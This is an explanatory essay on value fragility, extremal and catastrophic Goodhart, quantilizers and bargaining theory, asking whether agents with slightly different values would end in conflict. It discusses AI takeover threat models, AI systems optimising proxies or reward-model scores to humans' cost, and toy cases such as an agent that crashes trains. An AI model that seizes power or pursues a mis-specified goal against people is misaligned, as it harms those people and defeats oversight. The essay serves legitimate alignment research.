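# Whether strong optimisation turns small value differences between aligned agents into conflict

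## What exactly is claimed?

Value fragility is a thesis from the study of artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that a powerful agent will build a future worth little to anyone whose values differ even slightly from its own. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a company, a state or an AI system. Some writers on AI go further and expect two powerful agents with nearly the same values to become enemies.

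The claim that strong optimisation turns small value differences into conflict requires two steps. First, small differences in values must grow into large differences in preferred outcomes once the agents can search for the best possible outcome. Second, those large differences must produce conflict rather than compromise. Either step could hold without the other. Two neighbours with opposite tastes in furniture can live peacefully in separate houses, so large differences don't always lead to conflict. Conflict can also arise without large differences, as when two generals who agree about almost everything go to war over one town.

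The first step relies on two terms. A *utility function* gives each outcome a numerical score, and an agent with that function acts to make its score as high as possible on average over the things that might happen. An agent that scores one point per paperclip will give up ten certain paperclips for an even chance of thirty, because that chance averages fifteen. *Strong optimisation* means searching a very large space of outcomes and bringing about the one that scores highest on one's values. Someone who picks the tastiest tomato in a shop optimises weakly, while an agent that could rearrange a whole galaxy and looked for the arrangement with the most tomato flavour would optimise strongly.

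### From fragile value to human "paperclippers"

The first step goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals in detail. Each of his examples removes one part of human value. A mind with nearly all of human value but no dislike of repetition might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not discovery itself, would feel that it was finding things out while learning nothing. A mind indifferent to conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He thought some such losses would be fatal, though not all. In a later summary, he compared a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits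 right, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted.

The essay consists mostly of the conclusion and these illustrations. Yudkowsky referred readers to about three-quarters of his earlier posts for a defence of the conclusion. He was comparing people with machines, and his example of a machine with the wrong goal was the paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Readers asked about differences between people. In the comment thread that opens with the question *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader wrote that human moralities vary a good deal, so a future built on a weighted sum of them all might still be horrifying, though less so than a galaxy of paperclips.

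The best-known illustration of this idea comes from Alexander (2018), *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*. Grip strength and arm strength are correlated, yet the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Alexander argued that moral systems are similar. They agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, because people formed all of them on the same everyday cases. He compared them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it makes no difference which line a passenger takes, but further on one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. At the extremes, under utilitarianism (roughly, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing), the best outcome might be a universe filled with rats on heroin, while under a religious morality it might be everyone singing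 praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Alexander was not sure that his statistical comparison went far enough. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but the believer would see the utilitarian's ideal universe as an abomination rather than a second choice. This matters a lot for the second step, because two agents have much less to fight about if each would get its second-best future from the other's victory.

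In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) then applied the argument to human beings, asking whether most humans might be "paperclippers relative to each other". Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, share habits of thought and even blogging communities, but at the extreme the former want a universe of bliss and the latter want nothingness. Classical utilitarians might split further over the recipe for "hedonium", matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible. The reasoning behind value fragility is *extremal Goodhart*, in which two measures that agree on ordinary cases diverge at the extreme values that strong optimisation reaches. Carlsmith points out that people have stated this reasoning without setting a minimum difference in values for it to apply. He does not conclude that humans are paperclippers relative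 to each other. He thinks a great many people would create something far better than paperclips, and he is wary of judging anyone by the universe they would build as dictator.

One reader of the essay replied that if agents with different values were a danger just by existing, ordinary population growth would be bad for everybody already alive, which seems false. Another answered that ordinary life doesn't reach the extremes, so people may get along well today and still dread one another's ideal universe. Both could be right. The question between them is how well coexistence under weak optimisation predicts coexistence under strong optimisation.

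The second step, from different values to conflict, appears in Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024). He describes a picture that he finds in the background of much writing on AI, in which people and AI systems are in a battle for the future and each side regards the other's victory as the loss of nearly everything. He does not fully endorse this picture, and he treats the incentive to seize power as depending on several other factors too. Yudkowsky does not seem to think that different values always lead to conflict either. As Carlsmith reads him, AI systems with different values might well strike a deal with each other, and humans would miss out because they would be too weak to bargain.

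Yudkowsky has also moved his emphasis away from small differences. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith quotes him on why his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not rely heavily on the old thesis. Yudkowsky says current methods are too crude to produce "that kind of close miss". He expects AI goals to be badly wrong. The case of two agents with nearly the same values is therefore narrower than the danger he now stresses, and may be less likely to arise.

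### Values now and values on reflection

People revise their values when they think about them for longer, so a difference between two agents today might later vanish or grow. Carlsmith therefore separates two claims. The first, value fragility, concerns agents A and B whose values differ slightly *on reflection*, that is, after some idealised process of thinking those values through. If the claim is right, a future optimised very intensely for A's values will, by default, be quite low in value by B's. The second, "extremely non-convergent reflection", is that if two agents start with slightly different preferences, desires and moral convictions, the values they endorse on reflection will differ at least somewhat.

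An ordinary difference between two people implies that each would find the other's ideal future nearly worthless only if two claims both hold. The first is that their values would still differ after reflection. The second is that value is fragile, meaning that a small difference in values can make one agent's ideal future nearly worthless to another. Either claim can hold without the other. If people with very different upbringings would all reason their way to the same values, value could still be fragile, because an agent that stopped slightly short of those values might build something worthless by their standard. Small differences of temperament might instead survive any amount of thought but hardly matter, because the ideal futures they lead to look much alike. Someone who hopes that humans would agree in the end is disputing only the first claim. Carlsmith calls that hope a convenient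 empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Carlsmith also offers a version of value fragility that leaves out reflection and compares any two slightly different sets of values. This version suits AI systems better, since a system could optimise hard for a goal that it would have rejected after more thought. Either version applies to the real world only if real agents optimise very hard, which Carlsmith treats as a further assumption that is open to doubt. He also doubts that all sophisticated agents will maximise a utility function.

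Value fragility can also be one-sided. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist is fully satisfied by the ideal future of an agent that wants as many as possible, but the maximiser gets almost no value from a universe with only one paperclip. For each agent to fear the other's victory, value has to be fragile in both directions.

### "Aligned" and "slightly different"

In AI safety, a system is aligned with someone when it acts on that person's values or intentions, so "two aligned agents" can describe different kinds of pairs.

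The two agents may be aligned with the same people, like two assistants that look after the same patients in a hospital. Any difference between their values then comes from imperfect training. One might care about honesty and the other about what Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others.

The agents may instead be aligned with different people, in which case they would inherit their owners' disagreements even if perfectly aligned. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) predicts that agents even moderately aligned with their owners will both cooperate and compete, much as human societies do. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) attributes conflicts of interest among AI agents to individual objectives that clash over limited resources.

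Finally, two agents may be aligned with each other, meaning that they rank outcomes in the same way, whatever humans think of the ranking. Two paperclip maximisers with the same idea of a paperclip are aligned with each other, though neither is aligned with any person. The two-step argument is about this kind of alignment. Training two systems to serve the same people is one way to make their rankings similar.

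"Slightly different" is no clearer. Yudkowsky's examples delete a whole component of value, such as boredom, and Carlsmith passes on an observation by the researcher Katja Grace that this is a rather specific sort of slight difference. The hedonium factions keep every component and disagree about the exact shape of one. Agents might also share all their concerns and weigh them differently. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models alignment as a weight of this kind:

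AI's payoff = (1 − α) × output of the AI's own goal + α × human payoff

At α = 1, the AI wants exactly what humans want and no conflict remains. At α = 0, it cares about humans only as suppliers or obstacles. Mohseni warns that α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. An AI that is "90% aligned" in one set of units might be 50% aligned in another, so calling a difference in values small means little until someone fixes a scale.

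### Two identical egoists

Two agents can also have the same psychology and opposite aims. Carlsmith gives the case of Bob and Sally, who are both complete egoists. Bob wants good things for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally. Their aims would still be opposite if Sally were an exact copy of Bob. Both would describe their goal in the same words ("as much as possible for me"), but "me" would refer to a different person in each case.

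Philosophers call such values *agent-relative*: the agent cares about what happens to itself or to its own group. *Agent-neutral* values concern a state of the world, whoever benefits. Two copies of an agent that only wants less suffering in the world could give each other complete power without worry, provided each trusted the other's competence, but two copies of an egoist could not. Most people are in between, since they care strongly about themselves, their families and their communities, and less about strangers.

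For agent-relative values, the argument doesn't need its first step, and only the second is left to settle. The two egoists want incompatible things when the prize is a single sandwich, and neither has to search a vast space of outcomes to find that out. Two copies of one AI model are in the same position if each is instructed to get the best price for its own client. Similarity between agents is therefore a poor guide to harmony unless one knows what their values refer to.

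### Conflict, wasteful peace and unfair peace

Bargaining theory studies when conflicting aims lead to a fight. In a made-up example, two agents have 100 galaxies to divide, and each agent values every galaxy equally. A war would destroy 20 galaxies and give the other 80 to the winner, and each side has an even chance of winning.

The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if no deal is made, here 40 galaxies on average. Mohseni uses "disagreement" for whatever situation results when the parties stop cooperating, which need not involve war. The *bargaining range* is the set of deals that both sides prefer to the disagreement point, so it includes every division that gives each side more than 40 galaxies. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes at which no side can gain without another losing. It includes every division of all 100 galaxies, even 99 to 1.

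*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is a series about when research could help to prevent conflict between AGIs, AI systems with general intelligence. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defines a conflict as costly if there is an outcome that all the agents involved prefer to the one that comes about. The galactic war is costly by this definition because it leaves the winner with 80 galaxies and the loser with none, and both would have done better from a deal of 90 and 10. The definition depends on the agents' own preferences. If one side wanted only the other's ruin, there might be no deal that both preferred, and Clifton would not class their war as costly to the agents, however much it harmed everyone else.

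Taken literally, this definition also covers some peaceful outcomes. Suppose the two sides sign a treaty that gives them 45 galaxies each and leaves ten as an empty buffer zone. Both prefer this to war, but both would rather have 50 each. Neither has attacked the other, and a better treaty would remove the loss. It is clearer to reserve "conflict" for losses that come from fighting, from carrying out threats or from talks that break down, and to call the treaty a wasteful peace.

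*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a small case of this. Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, had to share food, water and firewood with the leader of another camping group. It asked what each side needed and proposed the split with the highest combined value, 39 points. The other leader threatened to walk away, and the model accepted a split worth 37, which avoided a breakdown. The lower total does not prove that both sides lost, since the other leader may have done better under the second split.

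A peace can be unfair without wasting anything. If one side in the example would win the war 19 times out of 20, the disagreement point becomes 76 galaxies for the stronger side and 4 for the weaker. Both would do better under a treaty of 90 and 10, which is also on the Pareto frontier. But if the weaker side held 20 galaxies before the two met, it has lost half of them without a war. Mohseni builds his argument on this gap between what a party had before the encounter and what it would get if talks failed. Bargaining protects only the latter, so an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both parties and still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met.

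## Do slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when optimised hard?

The answer depends on how the values differ. If two agents give every outcome nearly the same score, strong optimisation does little harm. But it can be disastrous if they disagree sharply about even a few outcomes, despite scoring all the others the same.

### A small difference at every outcome

Suppose that agents A and B score outcomes on a common scale, and that their scores for the same outcome never differ by more than e. Call A's favourite outcome a and B's favourite b. If A gets its way, B loses at most 2e compared with getting its own way:

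B's score for a ≥ A's score for a − e ≥ A's score for b − e ≥ B's score for b − 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on disagreement, and the middle step holds because A likes a at least as much as b. If e is 1 point and B's ideal future is worth 100 points to B, then A's ideal future is worth at least 98 to B. The proof doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, so the guarantee is the same whether A searches ten options or every possible arrangement of a galaxy.

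This limits how much B loses, but the two agents' favourite outcomes can still look completely different. Suppose the agents have ten fields to plant. A gets 1.01 points from each field of forest and 1 point from each field of meadow, while B's scores are the other way round. A would plant only forest and B only meadow, but B would still get 10 points from A's forest, compared with 10.1 from its own meadow. The *value overlap* is the share of its best achievable value that one agent gets from the other's ideal outcome. Here it is 99%. This share matters more for conflict than how different the two outcomes look, since B has little reason to fight over a tenth of a point.

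Using the guarantee requires knowing e, which means comparing the two agents' scores at every possible outcome, including ones nobody has imagined. In practice, people compare values on a sample of cases and see how often the agents agree.

### A small difference on average

Suppose now that each agent's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.95. For any option,

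B's score = 0.95 × A's score + a random remainder

where the remainder has nothing to do with A's score and a standard deviation of about 0.31. A looks through a million options and takes its favourite. The highest of a million draws from a bell curve is 4.86 on average, so B's score for A's favourite averages 0.95 × 4.86, or 4.62. B's own favourite would give it 4.86. Counting from the average option as zero, the value overlap is 95%, and only about two options in a million would score above 4.62 for B.

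A longer search does not reduce this share. With a trillion options, A's favourite scores about 7.11 for A and 6.75 for B. B's loss grows from 0.24 to 0.36 points, but B's score is still 95% of A's. Alexander's example of grip and arm strength works the same way.

The 2e guarantee is very loose here. The largest disagreement between A and B on any of the million options is about 1.6 points, so the guarantee only rules out losses above 3.2. B's average loss is far smaller because A's favourite option is rarely the one they disagree about most.

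These results depend on the model's bell curves, under which the two scores are related in the same way among the best options as among ordinary ones. Extremal Goodhart, where two measures diverge at extreme values, occurs when that relationship changes among the best options.

### Rare but large differences

A small change to the example cuts the value overlap from 95% to 32%. Suppose B's scores follow the same bell curve, and A agrees with B exactly on all but ten of the million options, which A gives a bonus of 20 points each. The correlation between the agents rises to 0.998, but A's favourite will be one of those ten, and the best of ten ordinary options is worth only about 1.54 to B. If A gives the bonus to just one option, the correlation rises further to 0.9998 and B gets 0 on average, the same as from an option picked at random.

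Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They studied chatbots trained to score well on a learned measure of human approval, and treated that score as the true value of an answer plus an error. For two agents, A and B, the score is how much A values an outcome, the true value is how much B values it, and the "error" is whatever A cares about and B doesn't.

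The result depends on whether the error in the score is light-tailed, like human height, or heavy-tailed, like wealth. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but some people are many thousands of times richer than average. Kwa and colleagues considered choosing at random among options that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold without limit. If the error has a light enough tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen options also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value falls back to that of an option picked at random from the full set. Very high scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors, which are much more common than exceptionally good options.

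Kwa and colleagues also examined two scoring models available at the time. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, rated 16,000 short texts written by a language model, and its ratings looked roughly like a bell curve. That suggests light-tailed errors, though it is weak evidence about today's much larger systems. Even for the older models, light-tailed errors may not be enough, because the good result also requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real scoring models violate.

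An example from Kwa and colleagues shows why independence between error and value matters. Suppose the scores of very good and very bad options contain no error, while those of mediocre options contain a lot of light-tailed noise. The noise averages out to zero, but a high enough threshold selects almost only mediocre options with large positive errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found in 2023 that optimising hard for a learned score eventually lowered true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think some dependence between error and value probably explains this.

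### One disagreement can be enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) is about how close two sets of values must be to rule out disaster. In its imagined scenario, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world. The paper examines whether a disastrous set of values could pass the test.

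Their definition of an optimiser covers many kinds of agent. An optimiser takes a probability for each state of the world, a value function to pursue and an amount of optimising power, k, and produces new probabilities. When k is zero, the probabilities don't change. Increasing k never lowers the expected value of the function. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where the function is at or near its maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state by exp(k × value) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

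They call a value function *catastrophic* if, in the limit of unlimited power, every such optimiser pursuing it drives expected human value to its lowest possible level. In their milder version, human value ends up at or below some chosen level.

The simplest model has N possible states, and the agent and the humans each have a value function that scores every state from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). The test limits the fraction of states on which the two functions can disagree. If the humans don't score any state as perfect, a catastrophic function can pass whenever this limit is at least 1/N, which allows one disagreement. One such function is a copy of the humans' function with the worst state's score changed to 1.

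The more futures people would be completely happy with, the more disagreements it takes to make a function catastrophic. If humans give m states the full score of 1, a catastrophic function has to lower the score of every one of them and also promote the worst state. It therefore needs at least m + 1 disagreements, provided the human scores take at least three different values.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction. Two trains approach, and the agent controls two switches. The humans want both trains to go straight on. If only one train turns, it is delayed, but if both turn, they crash.

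| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans about three of the four states, but it will crash the trains. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all four states equally likely, expected human value starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.38 when k is 5, 0.26 when k is 10, and less than 0.0001 when k is 100. The 2e guarantee doesn't help, because the agents differ by 1 point over the crash, which is the full length of the scale.

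In the first model, each state is separate from the others. Values usually change gradually, though, so an agent that gets one state badly wrong should get its neighbours wrong too, which would make the mistake easier to find. The second model therefore treats each state of the world as a point in a box with any number of dimensions, and requires both value functions to be continuous. An agent passes the test if its values differ from human values by more than a small tolerance on only a small fraction of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic function can still pass, however small the tolerance and the fraction, because the agent's values can match human values except for a thin spike around the state that humans like least.

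A tall, thin spike has to be steep, so a limit on steepness helps rule such spikes out. Suppose the difference between the two value functions changes by at most 10 points from one side of the box to the other, and that it exceeds 0.01 on less than a thousandth of the box. In one dimension, the difference can't reach 0.02 anywhere, because a spike that tall would exceed 0.01 on at least a thousandth of the box. The 2e guarantee then limits the loss to 0.04. In a hundred dimensions, the same reasoning gives no useful limit, because a spike that is quite wide in every direction still fills only a tiny fraction of the box. The real world has an enormous number of dimensions, so agreement on a random sample is poor evidence of agreement at the extremes unless the values are very smooth.

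### Different weights and missing values

People who disagree about values tend to care about the same things in different proportions, and seldom agree on everything except one bizarre outcome. Cross and colleagues' third model covers this case. In it, human value increases with each attribute on a list, such as happiness or the number of cats. The agent also wants more of each attribute, but may trade them off at different rates than humans do.

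An agent that optimises hard for several attributes ends at a point where it can't increase one without reducing another. There are many such points, and for each one, some possible agent prefers it to all the others. Humans are therefore safe from every agent of this kind only if they could live with every one of those points. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It could still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible.

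How much humans lose from a difference in weights depends on which worlds are possible. Take two attributes, x and y, and suppose that humans value 2x + y while the agent values x + 2y. If the attributes trade off one for one, so that x + y is at most 10, the agent puts everything into y, and humans get 10 points out of a possible 20. If each attribute becomes harder to increase the more of it there already is, so that x² + y² is at most 100, the agent chooses a mixture, and humans get 17.9 points out of a possible 22.4, or 80%. A difference in weights can push humans to their worst possible outcome only if the set of possible worlds has a shape that Cross and colleagues regard as unnatural.

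Ignoring an attribute altogether is a bigger difference, closer to Yudkowsky's examples of missing boredom or missing consciousness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that if the agent's optimisation converges, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it further and use the freed resources for something it wants.

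Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but the system tracks only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The system instead raises revenue and engagement to 7.07 each and lets diversity and wellbeing fall as far as they can. If they can't fall below zero, the total is 14.1, or 71% of the best, which is a real loss but not a near-total one.

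In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation leads to much worse outcomes when the ignored attributes can fall much further. They assume that moving far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or very bad. Under that assumption, for any outcome, however bad, optimisation will lead to a worse one if the ignored attributes can fall far enough.

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition fails to capture when optimisation does harm. In his example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, and resources are limited. The best possible world has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that cares only about happiness produces 4.25 of it and no beauty. This leaves people worse off if the world started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better off if it started with 2 of each, a total of 4. The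 condition holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish harm from benefit. It also excludes any values that set a limit on how bad things can get, although ignoring beauty would do damage under those values too.

Neth proposes a different condition, which is that some ignored attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it reached its minimum would be worse than the present one. If this holds, optimisation that settles will leave people worse off than they are now. The condition seems plausible for something like consciousness or freedom, and less so for the variety of breakfast cereals. Neth points out that the result doesn't show how quickly things go wrong, and things may well improve for a while first.

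### Is a typical small difference this bad?

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass a strict test, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show such values are likely to turn up. They regard the spike in their proof as unnatural, and expect most natural value functions that pass a strict test to be good for people. To work out the odds, one would need to know how often training produces each possible value function. Training might favour simple functions, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so that idea doesn't give an answer without further assumptions.

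The odds that training errors change which state an agent likes best can vary a great deal. In the railway example, suppose that training gets one of the four states wrong at random and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. The agent will prefer the crash only if the mistake concerns the crash and the new score is above 0.9, which happens one time in forty. Now suppose there are a million states, the best of which is worth 0.9 to humans, and that training gives random scores to 1% of them. About 1,000 states will get an undeserved score above 0.9. The agent's favourite will almost certainly be one of those, and on average humans will like it no more than a state picked at random. When errors are large, scattered and unrelated to human value, a wide enough search will usually find a spike that nobody designed.

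Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that real differences in values resemble the removal of a whole component of value. She argues that removing one component reveals little about what happens when every component is slightly off. By the same reasoning, she writes, one could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. But a system trained on many photographs of faces doesn't leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. A person writing down human values from memory might likewise leave one out.

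Grace also points out that if people's values still differ after long reflection, human values fill a region rather than a single point. An AI system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse for you, on average, than a future controlled by some other person. She says nobody knows how close to human values is close enough. She accepts that a future shaped by someone else might be a huge loss by your own standards, but in that case the problem is much more general than AI.

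I think Grace's objection is strong against the claim that any slight difference is fatal, but her analogy with faces is weaker. A face generator produces typical faces and doesn't search through all possible images for the one with the highest score. Its success is evidence of agreement on ordinary cases, which believers in extremal Goodhart already accept. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) replies point by point and argues that existing work has already dealt with her objections or that a slightly different version of the case for AI risk avoids them.

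Grace adds that she can't think of a concrete slight difference that would be a disaster. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers a possible example, an agent that values a means to its goal a little for its own sake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reaching the goal is worth 100 points but takes 1,000 steps each time, so an agent that keeps reaching it earns 0.1 points per step. If the agent mistakenly gets 5 points for every step it spends in a state that is useful only as preparation, it will stay there for ever and never reach the goal.

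This mistake is easy to imagine, since people sometimes make it with money. Whether it is small depends on the comparison, because five points is only a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal but fifty times what the goal yields per step. The example is therefore consistent with the 2e guarantee, and it shows how easy it is to misjudge the size of a difference in values by looking at single moments rather than whole histories.

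### Optimising less hard

If the danger comes from searching for the very best option, an agent could search less hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise way to do this, called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10%.

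A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of a base distribution of actions makes any given action at most ten times as likely as it was in that distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of acting on the base distribution directly, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. For the top hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. If a careless human would cause a disaster one time in a billion, a quantilizer using the top hundredth of that human's distribution would do so at most one time in ten million.

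The example with a million options and ten bonuses shows both the benefit and the drawback of using a quantilizer. If A picks at random from its top 1%, it chooses among 10,000 options and has a one in a thousand chance of landing on one of the ten with a bonus. B then gets 2.66 points on average, compared with 1.54 when A takes its favourite. If the two agents had agreed completely, taking the favourite would have given both of them 4.86, and a quantilizer gives up 45% of that.

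The method also depends on the base distribution. Limiting harm to ten times the usual level helps little if ordinary actions are already dangerous. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. An agent that makes ten separate choices, each from the top tenth, can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably fast way to compute what the agent should do, under certain assumptions about how harms add up.

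Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also depends on how the stated goal can be wrong. The guarantee is useful when the goal may greatly overestimate an action's value but can underestimate it by at most a fixed amount. If the error could be any size in either direction, only imitating the human demonstrations comes with a guarantee.

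Carey then tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks with flawed goals: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers beat the full optimiser on all three. In the hopping task, the goal rewarded leaning forward, so the full optimiser fell over. Choosing from the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

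A designer who suspects a mistake in the goal has a good reason to build a quantilizer. Grace similarly argues that if systems that maximise a slightly wrong goal cause a lot of damage, customers will prefer systems that maximise less. These reasons don't apply when A's values are not a mistake. In the example, A really does want the bonus of 20 points. It gets about 21.5 points by taking its favourite option and about 2.7 by picking from its top 1%. Holding back would mean giving up most of what it wants for B's sake, so B would probably have to offer something in return.

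## When does a difference in values make fighting worth its cost?

An agent has good reason to offer a rival concessions to avoid a fight, because fighting uses up resources. Political scientists have worked out this reasoning for states. They used to explain a war by what the winner gained, but the field now treats war as a failure of bargaining (Lake and Wan, 2025).

### Fearon's puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both sides lose something by fighting. Even if the winner gains more than it loses, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same settlement without a war. To explain a war, we therefore have to show why the two sides didn't find a deal that both preferred, as well as why war looked attractive to a leader.

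In his example, two people have to divide $100. Either can refuse to bargain and fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that leaves each of them more than $30. These splits cover a range of $40, which equals their combined cost of fighting.

In general, let A win with probability p, and measure each side's cost of war on a scale where winning everything is worth 1 and losing everything is worth 0. War is then worth p − A's cost to A, and 1 − p − B's cost to B. Both sides prefer any deal that gives A a share between

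p − A's cost and p + B's cost

The bargaining range is the set of ways to divide the prize that both sides prefer to fighting. The balance of power determines where the range lies, and the costs of war determine how wide it is. If A is likely to win, it can insist on most of the prize, but both sides still prefer some division to fighting.

The two people in the example want exactly opposite things, since every dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. So opposed aims are not enough to make fighting worthwhile, which is a problem for the claim that different values lead to conflict.

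Two of the three assumptions behind Fearon's result are that both sides recognise a single true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ, and that neither side likes risk for its own sake. If both dislike risk, there are deals they prefer to war even when war has no cost. Fearon thinks few leaders have liked risk, with Hitler as a possible exception, but an artificial agent could. Suppose that two agents each value a share of the galaxies at the square of that share, so that half the galaxies are worth only a quarter as much as all of them. With even odds and a cost of 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each agent and an equal split only 0.25. No division satisfies both, because each would need at least 63% of the galaxies. They could still toss a coin for everything, which is worth 0.5 to each.

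The third assumption is that the two sides can divide whatever they are fighting over. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war after a dispute about which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one of them could hold. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could explain a war, but he doubts that many prizes are really indivisible. States can pay each other or link one issue to another, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. The remaining difficulty is getting the loser of a lottery to accept the result, which is a problem of trust.

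### Adding value overlap

Fearon's model can be extended to agents who partly like each other's ideal futures. This extension is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it on real agents. Each agent values its own ideal future at 1 and the other's at s, the value overlap. If they divide the resources, each builds its own ideal with its share. If they fight, the winner takes all the resources, and fighting reduces each agent's total value by c, whoever wins.

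A share of x for A is worth x + s(1 − x) to A, because A gets full value from its own part and a fraction s from B's. War is worth p + s(1 − p) − c to A. A prefers the deal when

x + s(1 − x) ≥ p + s(1 − p) − c

which simplifies to

x ≥ p − c/(1 − s)

The same steps show that B accepts any share for A up to p + c/(1 − s). The bargaining range is therefore 2c/(1 − s) wide, unless it is cut off at 0 or 1. The table shows the range for two equally strong sides, first with a moderate cost of war and then with a very small one.

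| Value overlap (s) | Shares for A that both accept, c = 0.1 | Shares for A that both accept, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.499 to 0.501 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.498 to 0.502 |
| 0.9 | any share | 0.49 to 0.51 |

At an overlap of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, each side would rather surrender everything than fight, because surrender is worth 0.9 to it and war only 0.85. The range of deals that both sides prefer to war therefore widens as their values get closer and narrows if value is fragile. But even if the other side's ideal future is worth nothing, the range is still as wide as in Fearon's original model.

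In the million-option example, small differences on every option gave an overlap of 95%, and neither agent would fight if the cost was 0.1. Sharp disagreement about ten options gave an overlap of 32%. At the same cost, both agents would then accept a split only if each received between about 0.35 and 0.65 of the resources, so either would fight rather than accept a quarter.

Fearon anticipated part of this when he pointed out that his costs are relative to what each side could gain by winning. They are therefore large if two states have little to gain from beating each other, even if a war would do hardly any damage. In the extended model, winning rather than losing is worth 1 − s, so Fearon's relative cost is c/(1 − s).

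### When the range becomes very narrow

The second column of ranges matters because the losses from a war over the long-run future might be very small compared with the prize. If a war destroyed one planet and the winner received a galaxy, c would be tiny. Closer values still help in that case, but much less. Even with an overlap of 0.9, each side would fight rather than accept 48% of the resources.

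A narrow range also leaves little room for error. If both sides are too optimistic about winning, each demands more, and the range disappears once their estimates of A's chance differ by more than 2c/(1 − s). With no overlap, they can still find a deal when their estimates differ by up to 20 percentage points if c is 0.1, but only 0.2 points if c is 0.001. Fragility and small costs therefore make peace depend on very accurate estimates, though they don't cause a war by themselves.

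How much a side loses by fighting also depends on its power relative to its opponent. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applied Fearon's model to humans and AI systems of roughly human ability. He left out much more capable systems because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap in power becomes extreme, so it has little reason to bargain.

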